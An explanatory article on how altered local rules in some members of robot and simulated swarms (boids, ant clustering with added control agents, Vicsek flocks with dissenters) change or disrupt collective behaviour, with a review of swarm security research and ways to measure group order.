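# How altered local rules make swarms behave harmfully, and how collective behaviour can be monitored

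## What a swarm is and what it means to alter its local rules

A swarm is a group of agents without a central controller, whose overall behaviour arises from interactions between neighbours. The agents can be animals, robots or computer programs. Each follows a local rule, which determines how it responds to what it can sense nearby or to messages it has recently received. Flocks of starlings and colonies of ants are natural examples. Engineers have copied them in robot swarms for jobs such as monitoring pollution or searching a disaster area, partly because a swarm of many cheap machines can continue a task after losing some of them.

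That kind of robustness covers robots that drop out, but not robots that stay in the group and behave differently, which researchers have studied much less. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) note in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* that most of the literature assumes every agent functions and cooperates.

### Flocks and ant trails

The usual introduction to swarms is a piece of computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each bird. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, which later writers call separation, alignment and cohesion:

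1. Separation: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Alignment: match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion: stay close to nearby flockmates.

The order of the three urges matters because a boid has limited acceleration and uses it to avoid collisions first. An early version averaged the urges, which worked tolerably in open air. Near an obstacle, though, an urge to turn left and an urge to turn right could cancel out, and the boid would fly more or less straight on.

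The restriction to nearby flockmates matters even more. Each boid reacts only to those within a small sphere around it, and more strongly to the closer ones. The program contains no description of a flock, but boids released near one another soon head the same way, small groups merge into larger ones, and a large group can split to pass an obstacle. Reynolds remarked that real flocks give a strong impression of central control, although all the evidence points to individual birds acting on what they perceive around them.

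His abandoned drafts show how changing a rule can alter a flock. Before he settled on local cohesion, he had each boid steer towards the centre of the whole flock. The members of a widely scattered flock then all converged on one point at the same time. A flock with this rule also cannot split around an obstacle. Replacing "nearby flockmates" with "all flockmates" is a small change, but it produced motion that did not look like flocking. Every boid followed the changed rule in this case, and the effect is harder to work out when only a few do.

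Ants can coordinate without meeting. An ant that has found food leaves a scent on the ground as it walks home. Another ant that crosses the scent follows it to the food and lays more scent on its own way back, and soon there is a busy trail that no ant planned. Coordination through marks left in a shared environment is called stigmergy, a term the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959. Because the marks remain, an ant can influence others that pass long after it has gone.

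### Emergence and feedback

Flocks and trails are examples of emergence, which is group behaviour that no single agent's rule describes. Hamann (2008), in *Space-Time Continuous Models of Swarm Robotic Systems*, uses a similar working definition, in which a system is emergent if the group behaves in ways that nobody explicitly programmed into the individuals. He calls this definition "maybe even inoffensive" and adds that the field has not agreed on a better one.

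Much emergent behaviour comes from positive feedback, in which each agent that adopts a behaviour makes others more likely to adopt it. On a scent trail, for example, more ants lay more scent, which draws more ants. Negative feedback limits this growth, as when scent evaporates from a trail that leads to an exhausted food source. Hamann lists both among the principles of self-organisation, along with many interactions and the amplification of random fluctuations. Positive feedback can turn a chance event that would vanish among independent agents into something the whole group does, and it can do the same with a deliberate change to one agent.

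In an invented example, ten robots, numbered 0 to 9, wait at a base to go out and search a field. Each robot leaves once it has counted as many departures as its own number. Robot 0 leaves at once, robot 1 leaves after counting one departure, robot 2 after counting two, and so on until all ten are in the field.

If robot 1 instead leaves only after two departures, robot 0 still sets off, but robots 1 and 2 are now both waiting for a second departure, and nobody else moves. One robot searches the field and nine stay at the base, although nine of the ten rules are unchanged and the average number of departures a robot waits for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The same change to robot 9 would have lost the search a single robot. Sociologists use this kind of reasoning, in what they call threshold models, to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical crowd goes home.

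The swarm in this example is more brittle than most real swarms because its robots never act at random. A robot that sometimes left the base by mistake would restart the chain, so a little randomness can protect a group against an altered member.

An order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of the whole group, helps describe such changes. For a flock it is usually the agreement between headings, which runs from 0 when the headings cancel out to 1 when all members point the same way. For robots driving in a ring, *Indirect Swarm Control* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called circliness, which is the difference between the farthest and nearest robots' distances from the group's centre, divided by the nearest robot's distance. A perfect ring scores 0. If the farthest robot is 12 centimetres from the centre and the nearest is 10, the score is 0.2.

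The critical fraction is the share of altered agents at which the group's behaviour changes in kind. In the search example, altering one robot in ten is enough if it is robot 1, but does almost no damage if it is robot 9. The critical fraction therefore depends on the rule, the group and the pattern of contact, so there is no reason to expect the figure from one system to hold in another.

### Why the rule does not reveal the group, or the group the rule

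A swarm's behaviour is hard to predict from its local rules. Hamann reports that a robot swarm often behaves in ways that contradict its programmer's intuition, because nobody can foresee the effects of so many encounters between robots. Reynolds wrote every line of his boids' behaviour himself, yet he still complained of flocks that did not move as he intended.

Vega and colleagues show how far one rule can stretch. Their robots drive forward at constant speed and have a single sensor, which registers only whether another robot is in view. If one is, the robot turns one way; if not, it turns the other way. That is the entire rule. In simulation it produced a stable ring, a pulsating ring, a rough ellipse, disorganised motion, a ring that kept collapsing and re-forming, and a group that broke into pieces. Which of these appeared depended on the number of robots, their speed and turning rate,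 the range and width of their view, and where they started. (The researchers drew some of the boundaries by eye, so the count of six is partly a matter of taste.)

They also proved a condition under which a perfect ring can sustain itself. The angle of view must equal 360 degrees divided by the number of robots, and the robots must be able to turn tightly enough for the range of their sensors. Six robots need a view of 60 degrees, and eight need 45. Adding two robots with the same rule to a group of six takes it outside the proof, though it may still form some sort of ring. A swarm's behaviour can change when nobody has altered its members' rules, which makes it harder to blame an altered agent.

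Inferring local rules from collective behaviour is no easier. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes six dots evenly spaced around a circle and moving round it in step. The dots could be parts of one rigid object, like the horses on a merry-go-round, or separate objects that ignore each other while an outside force carries them round. They could also be robots with the two-way turning rule just described, or robots with a more elaborate controller that an engineer designed to hold a circle around a target. The positions over time are the same in all four cases.

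This makes altered agents harder to find, because the size of a change in the group's behaviour is a poor guide to the size of the change in the rule, and a group can show a familiar pattern even when its members are not following the familiar rule.

### Whether emergence depends on the observer

Vega and Nowzari use their circle to make the stronger claim that emergence, and even whether something is a swarm, depends on what the observer knows. When two people watch the same motion, one who believes the dots are bolted together sees no emergence, while one who knows they are robots reacting to one another sees a swarm.

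Others define emergence without reference to the observer's knowledge. According to Vega and Nowzari's survey of the dispute, A. J. Ryan ties emergence only to the scope and resolution of an observation, meaning how much of the system one looks at and how finely. Hermann Kopetz and colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if it is conceptually new with respect to the parts, so a result that merely surprises somebody does not qualify. Carlos Gershenson points out that if emergence did mean surprise, it would be "a measure of our ignorance" and would shrink as science advanced. Vega and Nowzari agree that a label should not change in this way, and they propose attaching every classification to a stated body of knowledge.

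The circle example probably does not support their whole conclusion. A merry-go-round and a ring of reacting robots work differently whether or not anybody knows it, and an observer who takes one for the other is mistaken. Their own formal definitions are based on whether each agent's motion depends on the others, which is a fact about the system. The example does show that trajectories alone cannot settle the question. Somebody also has to choose which patterns count as group behaviour, and it is hard to make that choice independent of the observer. A person monitoring a swarm faces both problems in practice, whichever side of the dispute is right.

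### Local rule injection and where altered rules come from

Local rule injection means changing the local rule that some members of a swarm follow, or adding members that follow a different rule. The phrase is not standard in swarm research. Researchers call these members dissenters, detractors, zealots, control agents or Byzantine robots, depending on their field, and "altered agent" can cover all of them.

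Some definitions of a swarm exclude groups in which only some members follow altered rules. Vega and Nowzari require a swarm's members to be similar, so a flock with a few deviant birds would count as two interacting swarms. The choice of definition doesn't change the dynamics. Vega and Nowzari describe it as semantic, and many of the researchers they cite allow mixed groups.

A rule can change through tampering, partial failure, deliberate design or the influence of other members.

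Security researchers worry most about tampering. In *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*, Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2008) describe an attacker who captures a robot, modifies it and puts it back to influence the swarm's behaviour. They considered this attack unique to swarm robotics. An attacker may also introduce their own robots. Higgins and colleagues also mention that a device from another swarm, with a different goal, could wander in by accident. Such a device works as its makers intended but is in the wrong swarm.

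If a local rule is what an agent does in response to its surroundings, then partial failure changes the rule even when the program stays the same. A robot with a bad wheel follows a different rule from neighbours running identical code. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of voting among real robots, some robots got stuck because of low-quality obstacle sensors or wheel actuators. These faults were usually temporary. When a motor broke permanently, the experimenters stopped and repaired the robot, which operators in the field may not be able to do.

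In deliberate design, somebody adds or alters members to steer the group. Control engineers call it pinning control when one or a few leaders inside a group guide the rest. Vega and colleagues also point to earlier simulations in which Hiroki Sayama mixed agents with different control rules and produced new collective behaviours. In deliberate design the rule is altered on purpose, and any harm is a side effect or the result of a misjudgement.

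Influence from other members is the hardest source to identify, because members of a swarm influence each other all the time. In the surveillance swarm that Wenger and colleagues study, this influence is normally harmless. Each robot broadcasts its position, the area is divided into patches made up of the points nearest to each robot, and each robot drives to the middle of its own patch. Repeating these steps spreads the swarm out evenly. If one robot instead drives straight to a spot to keep it to itself, the patches shift, the middles of the neighbouring patches move away from that spot, and the neighbours retreat. The neighbours are still following their original rule correctly, but they are responding to a robot that isn't.

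When agents can learn, influencing them alters the rule itself. Higgins and colleagues describe robots that learn what normal behaviour looks like so that they can recognise intruders. A malicious party can gradually shift the learned pattern until the robots accept the intrusion as normal. The robots would then continue to behave differently after the intruder had left. When agents remember opinions or messages, a changed rule is harder to distinguish from a changed memory, and it is not obvious that a sharp distinction is needed.

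The source of an alteration affects how it looks. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, a 2024 study, describes robots that jointly train a model by sharing the numerical weights each has learned. A faulty robot sends random weights, as a machine with an obstructed sensor might. A malicious robot resends the shared model from the previous round, which slows the training and may get past a filter for outliers. A "smart" robot takes the current weights and adds random changes about as large as the last genuine update. An attacker who knows the filter can aim just inside the normal range, which a broken robot makes no effort to do.

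### How surveys of swarm security classify malicious members

Higgins and colleagues believed in 2008 that theirs was the first attempt to categorise the security problems of robot swarms. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) still describes the research as in its infancy.

Some researchers classify threats to swarms using categories from computer security. In *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, Sargeant (2019) covers threats such as denial of service, masquerade, eavesdropping and the modification of data in transit, and distinguishes attacks on individual members from attacks on the swarm. Conventional defences help with many of these. In *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics*, Chen and Ng identify emergent behaviour as the main difference between a robot swarm and other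 ad hoc networks. This difference matters for security because a cryptographic key can prove which robot sent a message but not that the robot is following the right rule.

Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova (2024), in *Scenarios for Trust Management in Swarm Robotics*, offer a classification closer to behaviour. They collected robot swarm tasks from 19 papers, looked for ways an untrustworthy member could spoil each task, and arrived at seven classes.

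| Class of attack | What the malicious member does |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Lies about itself or its surroundings, alters messages it passes on, or ignores instructions |
| Communication channels | Leaks information, corrupts shared records or floods the channel |
| False performance promises | Takes on a task it will not finish in time, so that the others wait |
| Misuse of authority | Gives damaging orders or removes permissions, in swarms that have leaders |
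| Physical attacks | Destroys or carries off other robots, or changes the environment |
| Attacks on internal intelligence | Feeds false data to another robot's learning system |
| Decision-making attacks | Distorts or delays the group's choice through the way it votes |

The last class has several types. Contrarians always oppose the majority. "Wishy-washy" robots keep changing their opinion, which can end in deadlock. A "sect" never changes its opinion, and a bloc that holds a majority can decide the result. None of these robots has to break into anything, since a contrarian, for example, may send well-formed votes from a legitimate account.

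The taxonomy covers possible attacks more than documented ones, because Vojnar and colleagues found so little literature on attacks that they derived many of them by taking a task and negating it. Some of the classes also fall outside local rule injection. For example, a robot that leaks the swarm's position to a rival may not change the group's behaviour.

Many authors avoid the question of motive by using the word "Byzantine", a term from the theory of distributed computing. Zakir and colleagues apply it to any faulty or malicious robot that deviates from its intended specification, and *Swarm Oracle* also treats faults and attacks alike in its design. This is sensible for a defender, since the swarm has to cope either way, but it can mislead when results for one kind of Byzantine robot are assumed to hold for another. Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that had to estimate the share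 of white tiles on a floor, with a filter that rejected any report more than 0.10 from the group's average. Crude Byzantine robots always reported zero. Smarter ones reported the average minus 0.09, which passed the filter and pulled the estimate down.

### What counts as harm

In most of this work, harm means that the group no longer does what its operator, or the group itself, needed. Zakir and colleagues describe two forms of harm when robots must agree on the best of several options. The swarm may fail to agree, which they compare to a denial-of-service attack, or it may settle on a worse option. Computer scientists would call the first a loss of liveness, because the swarm no longer gets its work done, and the second a loss of safety, because it has done something wrong. A loss of safety in this sense need not involve danger to people. One of the liveness attacks in *Swarm Oracle* uses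 robots that do not vote.

The surveillance example of Wenger and colleagues fits the same pattern. The swarm stops watching the one place that mattered, but no robot breaks and the manoeuvre itself hurts nobody. Outsiders may suffer later from what happens there, just as they may suffer if a swarm sent to clean up an oil spill leaves the oil in the water. Vojnar and colleagues mention casualties as a possible result of attacks on swarms. However, the experiments nearly always measure lost function, such as an error in an estimate, a delay or an area left uncovered.

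Harm in this sense depends on the swarm's purpose. A few leaders that turn a group aside may work in the same way whether the operator added them to control the group or someone else added them to hijack it. Groups of live animals have no operator to define a purpose, so the natural comparison is with how the same group behaves without the altered members.

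## Ant clustering with agents added to prevent it

Some ants collect their dead. Workers pick up corpses scattered outside the nest, carry them about and put them down, and small piles soon appear. Over time the piles become fewer and larger, forming what biologists call cemeteries. Ants also cluster their brood inside the nest.

A simple simulation produces the same pattern. It also offers a way to study whether an operator can stop a swarm's unwanted behaviour by adding members that follow a different rule. Scheidler, Merkle and Middendorf (2013), in *Swarm controlled emergence for ant clustering*, tried several kinds of added agent. With one kind, adding many agents prevented the clustering, but adding relatively few made it stronger.

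### How simulated ants make piles

The simulated ants live on a grid of cells, each of which is empty or holds one item. They wander at random. An agent that carries nothing may pick up an item it comes across, and an agent with an item may drop it on an empty cell. Both probabilities depend on f, the fraction of nearby cells that hold items:

- Probability of picking up = (k1 / (k1 + f))²
- Probability of dropping = (f / (k2 + f))²

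The constants k1 and k2 are thresholds. An agent has a one in four chance of picking up an item when f equals k1, and the same chance of dropping one when f equals k2.

The same researchers, Merkle, Middendorf and Scheidler, described an earlier set of these experiments in detail in a 2008 chapter, *Organic Computing and Swarm Intelligence*. They set k1 to 0.05 and k2 to 0.03. An agent's neighbourhood was the 221 cells within ten steps of it along the rows and columns.

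In a sparse spot, where 1% of the nearby cells hold items, the probability of picking up an item is (0.05 / 0.06)², or about 69%, and the probability of dropping one is (0.01 / 0.04)², or about 6%. In a crowded spot, where half the nearby cells hold items, the probability of picking up falls to (0.05 / 0.55)², which is less than 1%, and the probability of dropping rises to (0.5 / 0.53)², or about 89%. The two probabilities are equal when about 3.9% of the nearby cells hold items (f ≈ 0.039), which is eight or nine items.

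Items therefore tend to leave sparse places and stay in crowded ones. When a pile grows by chance, ants become more likely to drop items there and less likely to pick them up, so the pile grows further. This positive feedback works by stigmergy.

Merkle and colleagues put 2,500 items and 50 agents on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. There were many small clusters after 100,000 steps, and far fewer, much larger ones after 50 million.

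### Adding agents instead of giving orders

Clustering is usually the goal of this model, which has inspired methods for sorting data. Merkle and colleagues chose to treat clustering as unwanted, so it is a "harm" here only because they defined it as one. They were working in organic computing, which builds computing systems from many autonomous parts, and were worried about what some of their colleagues call "negative emergence", group behaviour that the designers neither wanted nor foresaw.

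Several researchers had proposed preventing negative emergence with a supervisory layer, in which observers collect information about the system and controllers send instructions to its parts. Merkle and colleagues objected that such a layer restricts the autonomy the parts are supposed to have. The layer also needs a communication network to carry the instructions.

Their alternative, swarm controlled emergence, leaves the ordinary members unchanged and adds some that follow a modified rule. They called these added members anti-components in 2008 and control agents in 2013; other researchers use "anti-agents". Ideally, a control agent is similar enough to an ordinary agent to do some of the same work, though less efficiently. If it did the work equally well, the designer could give every member the new rule. Control agents give no orders, and in the clustering model they can affect ordinary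 agents only by moving items, so each ordinary agent keeps following its original rule.

Merkle and colleagues tested three such rules. A reverse agent swaps the two probabilities, so it tends to take items from crowded places and drop them in sparse ones. A random agent picks up every item it finds and then drops it with a probability of 10%, whatever is nearby. A deterministic agent also picks up every item it finds, but drops it only when no other item is in its neighbourhood.

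### The opposite rule did not produce the opposite effect

Reverse agents did not prevent clustering, even though they do the exact opposite of what makes the piles. Adding 100 of them to the 50 ordinary agents made little difference to the clusters after a million steps. Adding 5,000, a hundred for every ordinary agent, made the clusters more diffuse but left about as many of them.

Merkle and colleagues concluded that effective anti-clustering agents are not trivial to find, but they did not explain the failure. One possible reason, based on the formulas, is that a reverse agent leaving a pile with an item does not carry it far, because its probability of dropping the item is already 25% per step when 5% of the surrounding cells are full. It will often leave the item on the outskirts of the pile, where an ordinary agent can pick it up and put it back. This would explain why the edges of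 the clusters blurred but the number of clusters did not fall.

A deterministic agent has to carry its item into a clearing, at least eleven steps from any other item. Fifty of these agents prevented 50 ordinary agents from clustering the items, and they also broke up clusters that existed at the start of a run. The items ended up more evenly spaced than if they had been scattered at random.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the reverse agents, because Merkle and colleagues report their effect after one million steps and that of the other two kinds after 50 million. Reverse agents might be more or less effective in a longer run. Even so, the number of agents required depends heavily on the rule. Deterministic agents prevented clustering when they made up half of the swarm, while reverse agents had not done so after a million steps even when they made up 99% of it.

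### A few agents can strengthen the clustering

A hundred random agents prevented strong clustering, but smaller numbers seemed to improve it, depending on how one measures a cluster.

Merkle and colleagues used several measures. Hierarchical social entropy repeatedly merges the nearest groups of items until only one group is left, and adds up how divided the items are at each level. It is low when there are a few large clusters. Spatial entropy cuts the grid into small patches, here five cells by five, and measures how evenly the items are spread across them. It is low when the items are packed into few patches. These were the values after 50 million steps:

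| Random agents added to 50 ordinary agents | Hierarchical social entropy | Spatial entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.76 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 6.91 | 5.78 |
| 50 | 8.07 | 6.73 |
| 100 | 13.64 | 7.56 |

Ten random agents strengthened the clustering by the first entropy measure but weakened it slightly by the second. From pictures of the grid, Merkle and colleagues judged by eye that 50 random agents gave the strongest clustering of all, with clearly fewer clusters than in the ordinary swarm. By both entropy measures, however, that run was worse than the ordinary one. The visual judgement and the entropies probably disagree because the clusters were fewer but also looser, so the ranking of these runs depends on whether one wants few piles or compact ones.

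The effect of adding deterministic agents also reversed somewhere between 30 and 50 agents. Hierarchical social entropy fell to about 7 with none and to about 6 with 30, so the 30 agents strengthened the clustering they were added to prevent. With 50, entropy stayed above 14.

Merkle and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of the random agents. An ordinary swarm slows down once it has made several compact piles, because its agents rarely take items from them. Random agents loosen the piles a little. If they reduce the density around an item from 50% to 10%, for example, an ordinary agent's probability of picking it up rises from under 1% to about 11%. The agents then move more items, the smaller piles dissolve sooner, and their contents can end up in the larger ones. With too many random agents, even the large piles cannot hold together.

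Some direct evidence supports this explanation. In the runs with fewer and looser clusters, a larger share of the ordinary agents were carrying items late in the run. The explanation is plausible and resembles the search example with the ten robots, in which an occasional random departure could restart a stalled group. But Merkle and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism, which they could have done, for example, by loosening the piles without adding agents. They also do not say whether it explains the result with 30 deterministic agents.

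The size of the effect is also uncertain. Merkle and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, and their value for the ordinary swarm is 7.76 in one comparison and about 7 in the other. Rounding may explain some of that gap, but it is nearly as large as the improvement from 7 to 6. They also added control agents without removing any ordinary ones, so a swarm with ten random agents had 60 members instead of 50. A run with 60 ordinary agents would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra agents. The reversal is more credible because Scheidler and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2013, from what they describe as extensive simulations.

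### What an operator would have seen

The altered rule alone was not enough to predict whether clustering would increase or decrease. The rule most opposed to clustering barely affected it, while a rule that ignores density prevented it. The deterministic rule could increase or decrease clustering, depending only on how many agents followed it. Predicting the result would require knowing how many agents follow each rule and how the items they move alter the behaviour of the rest, which in practice meant running the simulation.

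A corrective rule can therefore worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose an operator adds deterministic agents a few at a time to break up clusters. At 30 agents, the clustering may be stronger than it was before any were added. The operator might reasonably conclude that the agents are harmful and withdraw them, although adding 20 more would have broken up the clusters. An operator with a limited budget might never add more than 30.

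A short test could also have been misleading. With 35 deterministic agents, the items were evenly spaced after 500,000 steps, so the intervention seemed to have worked, but the even spacing later broke down and clusters appeared. Merkle and colleagues tracked this with a third measure, the summary function J(r), which divides the share of items with no other item within distance r by the share of empty spots with no item within distance r. Its value is 1 for a random scatter, below 1 for clusters and above 1 for even spacing. After 20 million steps, it was about 0.5 at a distance of two cells and about 7 at a distance of seven. The items were clustered on a small scale and evenly spaced on a larger one, so an observer could have reported either pattern, depending on the distance they measured.

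Merkle and colleagues do not explain why the even spacing lasted so long and then failed. The deterministic agents may have removed small clumps as fast as they formed, until one happened to grow large enough for positive feedback to take over. If so, the delay depended partly on chance, and a second run might fail much earlier or later.

### Other swarms, and the limits of simulation

Brintrup, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Control of Emergence*, tried the same approach in particle swarms as well as ant colonies, studying both local and global anti-component strategies. A particle swarm is usually a search method in which each "particle" is a candidate solution to a problem and moves towards the best solutions that it and others have found. The particles influence each other through shared information, whereas clustering ants do so through the objects they move, so even the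 reversal may not carry over to particle swarms. Scheidler and colleagues concentrated on ant clustering and left the use of their own method in other swarms to future research.

More recently, researchers at Harvard built simple, ant-like physical robots that collectively build structures or demolish them depending on how two parameters are tuned (Nanowerk, 2026). This supports the narrower point that small changes in a rule can reverse what a group does, but it does not show how a minority of differently tuned robots would affect the rest.

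Ant clustering also happens outside simulations. Merkle and colleagues say that the basic model closely fits how real ants organise their cemeteries, and groups of physical robots have gathered and sorted Frisbees using even simpler rules. But that fit is for colonies in which every ant follows the ordinary rule. The experiments with control agents were run only in simulation, and some features of the simulation probably affected the result. The agents can walk across occupied cells, so a control agent can take an item from the middle of a pile, while a robot among real objects would mostly have to work at the edge. The agents also measure the exact density of items across 221 cells, and they never break down or push two objects at once.

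The simulations show that the reversal can happen when agents follow these rules exactly, but not whether it would happen among robots, or at what number. The thresholds of 30 and 50 come from one grid size, one density of items and one pair of constants, and a designer who changed any of these would have to find the turning point again.

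## A flock in which a few members stop aligning

In the ant model, agents affect each other only by moving items. The members of a flock react to each other directly, so a member that goes its own way can turn its neighbours off course, and those neighbours can then turn others. In the simplest case, some members keep travelling with the group but stop matching its direction. In *How many dissenters does it take to disorder a flock?*, Yllanes, Leoni and Marchetti (2017) made this change to 3% of the members of a simulated flock, and the flock soon lost its common direction.

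### The Vicsek model

Most research on this question builds on a model that Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995) introduced in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. It keeps only one of Reynolds's three rules, alignment, and adds errors. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It averages the headings of all agents within a fixed distance, including its own.
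2. It adds a random error to that average.
3. It moves a fixed distance in the resulting direction.

If each heading is an arrow of the same length, the average heading is the direction of the arrows' sum. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees therefore average to 0 degrees, not 180.

Alignment works by positive feedback. Once a patch of agents happens to share a heading, its members keep each other on that heading and turn nearby agents towards it. If agents make large errors in aligning, or are so sparse that they rarely meet, headings stay random and the group does not travel in any one direction. When the errors are smaller or the agents denser, the whole group settles on one direction, although the rule favours none. In simulations in Fava's doctoral thesis (2023/24), *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter*, the flock remained firmly ordered even though each agent averaged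 over about six headings and then erred by up to 32 degrees either way.

Physicists argued for years about whether the change from disorder to flocking is gradual or abrupt. According to Yllanes and colleagues, it is abrupt in the original model, but this is visible only in very large simulations.

Agents that follow the alignment rule without error can still fail to agree on a heading. *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents* (Han, Li and Guo, 2010) gives the example of six stationary agents at the corners of a hexagon, with headings of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Each agent can see only the two next to it, whose headings are 60 degrees to either side of its own. Their average is the heading it already has, so no agent ever turns.

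### The equations for aligners and dissenters

Yllanes and colleagues replaced the points of the Vicsek model with disks that push each other apart, which they considered closer to a dense human crowd. The disks move in a square box whose opposite edges join, so a disk that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each disk i has a heading θᵢ, the direction in which it propels itself. Most of the disks are aligners and obey two equations:

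- Velocity of disk i = v₀nᵢ + μ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ
- Rate of change of θᵢ = (1/τ)(ψᵢ − θᵢ) + ηᵢ

In the first equation, v₀nᵢ is the self-propulsion of disk i, where v₀ is the speed and nᵢ is an arrow of length 1 along the heading. Fᵢⱼ is the push from disk j on disk i, which is zero unless the two disks overlap and increases with the overlap. The constant μ converts force into speed.

In the second equation, ψᵢ is the direction the disk actually moves, which differs from its heading whenever other disks push it. The term (1/τ)(ψᵢ − θᵢ) turns the heading towards the actual motion, and τ sets how long the turn takes. The last term, ηᵢ, is random noise.

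An aligner therefore adopts the direction in which it moves when its neighbours push it, without using their headings. After many collisions, the headings converge.

A dissenter obeys the first equation without any change, but its second equation keeps only the noise:

- Rate of change of θᵢ = ηᵢ

Dissenters have the same size and speed as the rest, and they push and get pushed in the same way, but they don't turn to follow the push. Their headings drift slowly, so a dissenter typically travels about 20 disk radii before it loses its direction.

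The order parameter is

V = |(1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ/|vᵢ||

where N is the number of disks and vᵢ is the velocity of disk i. In words, one shrinks or stretches every velocity to length 1, adds these arrows and divides the length of the sum by N. For four agents:

| Directions of motion | Sum of the arrows | V |
|---|---|---|
| Four east | 4 east | 1 |
| Three east, one north | 3 east and 1 north, length √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0.79 |
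| Three east, one west | 2 east | 0.5 |
| Two east, two west | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, V is zero because two orderly pairs are moving apart, but V can also be zero when every agent is going a different way.

### Switching off alignment in 3% of a flock

Yllanes and colleagues started with only aligners, at random positions and with random headings. These formed a stable flock with V at about 0.91, the value it would have if every disk moved about 24 degrees to either side of the common direction. They then switched off the alignment term in 3% of the disks, and V collapsed in less time than the flock had taken to form.

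The dissenters' own motion accounts for very little of this fall in V. If they had scattered while all the others carried on as before, V would have fallen only to about 0.88. The rest of the fall came from the other 97%, whose rule had not changed. The disks stopped travelling together but stayed evenly spaced, because they push each other apart whether or not they form a flock.

Removing members from a flock disrupts it far less than making them stop aligning. When all the disks aligned, Yllanes and colleagues had to thin them out considerably before order broke down. A very small share of dissenters, which do not align, was enough to break down order, and that share was about the same in dense and sparser flocks, provided the flock was initially well ordered.

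### How few dissenters are enough

V falls gradually as the share of dissenters rises, so one needs some way to decide where order ends. Yllanes and colleagues used the size of the fluctuations in V, which they call the susceptibility:

χ = L²(⟨V²⟩ − ⟨V⟩²)

Here L is the side of the box in disk radii, and the angle brackets stand for averages over time and over repeated runs. The bracketed difference is the variance of V. χ is small when V stays steady, whether high, as in a firm flock, or low, as in a thoroughly disordered group. In between, the group keeps gaining and losing its common direction, and χ is large. If L is 200 and V spends half its time at 0.90 and half at 0.92, χ is 40,000 × 0.0001, or 4. If V instead splits its time equally between 0.2 and 0.8, χ is 3,600. This rise is why fluctuations are a possible warning sign.

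In a box of side 200, χ peaked when about 1% of the disks were dissenters. With disks covering 40% of the area, the box holds about 5,100, so 1% is about 50 disks and 3% is about 150. When Yllanes and colleagues let aligners average over neighbours up to three disk radii away, the peak stayed at 1%, but V fell more slowly beyond it, so it took more dissenters to remove the last of the order.

The position of the peak depends on the size of the box. To estimate the critical fraction for a very large flock, Yllanes and colleagues measured the correlation length, roughly the distance over which disks' directions are related, in boxes of side 100, 200 and 400. As the box gets larger, this length grows faster than the box in a flock but stops growing in a disordered group. Exactly at the transition, the ratio of the length to the box's side should be the same at every size. The curves of this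 ratio for the three boxes crossed where about 0.4% of the disks were dissenters.

That is 4 disks in every 1,000, or 80 in a flock of 20,000, which is about the number of disks in the largest box at 40% cover. Eighty dissenters might not be enough to break up a flock that size, because in any finite box the peak lies above 0.4%. The figure also rests on only three box sizes. Yllanes and colleagues suspect that the transition would be abrupt in much larger systems, where the smooth behaviour behind their estimate would no longer hold. They consider their sizes relevant to human crowds and suggest that a few people moving about at random could break up a dangerous surge, but this is speculation, because they simulated disks rather than people.

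### Why moving dissenters do more damage than fixed obstacles

Yllanes and colleagues also replaced the dissenters with immobile disks of the same size, which do not align with the flock either. They found that χ peaked when these obstacles made up about 5% of the disks, compared with 1% for dissenters. The box used for this comparison held about 3,800 disks, so about 190 obstacles had the effect of 38 dissenters.

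Each obstacle left a small wake of misaligned disks, while the flock beyond the wake stayed in order. An aligner that runs into an obstacle soon passes it and rejoins neighbours that are still on course. A dissenter moves at the same speed as the aligners and can stay in contact with them long enough to turn them. It also carries the disturbance to new places, so over time it affects many more aligners than an obstacle does.

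Yllanes and colleagues supported this explanation with a simplified theory in which dissenters act as additional noise on the aligners. If D is the strength of the ordinary noise, the effective strength is

D′ ≈ D[1 + (a⁴ρρ_D/4π)(J/D)²]

where a is the range of alignment, ρ and ρ_D are the numbers of aligners and dissenters per unit of area, and J is the rate at which aligners turn. What matters most is J/D, which compares how fast aligners turn with how fast a dissenter's heading drifts. In the simulations it was about 2,000. With disks covering half the area and 1% of them dissenters, the formula makes the noise about 80 times stronger. If dissenters changed heading faster than aligners could respond, they would do little harm, since nobody would have time to follow them.

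The formula is only a rough guide. It describes points that copy their neighbours' headings rather than disks that collide, and Yllanes and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement. It also implies that the damage should depend strongly on D, but the critical fraction hardly changed when they varied the noise for all disks. A better test of the explanation would be to change only the dissenters' noise.

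Obstacles can sometimes disrupt a flock at least as much as members that stop aligning. Fava reviews later simulations in which a single round obstacle, about ten times as wide as the zone in which an agent notices others, destroyed order in a very large flock of Vicsek agents. This happened only near the threshold at which flocking begins, and only when agents slid along the obstacle's surface and kept their old heading. The two streams passing round the obstacle then met on the far side and formed a dense clump, which could slide back, break away and travel against the flock as a widening band. In a related model whose agents can move in only two opposite directions, clumps moving against the flock sometimes form by chance and spread, so a flock can collapse without an altered member or an obstacle.

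### A test with brass rods

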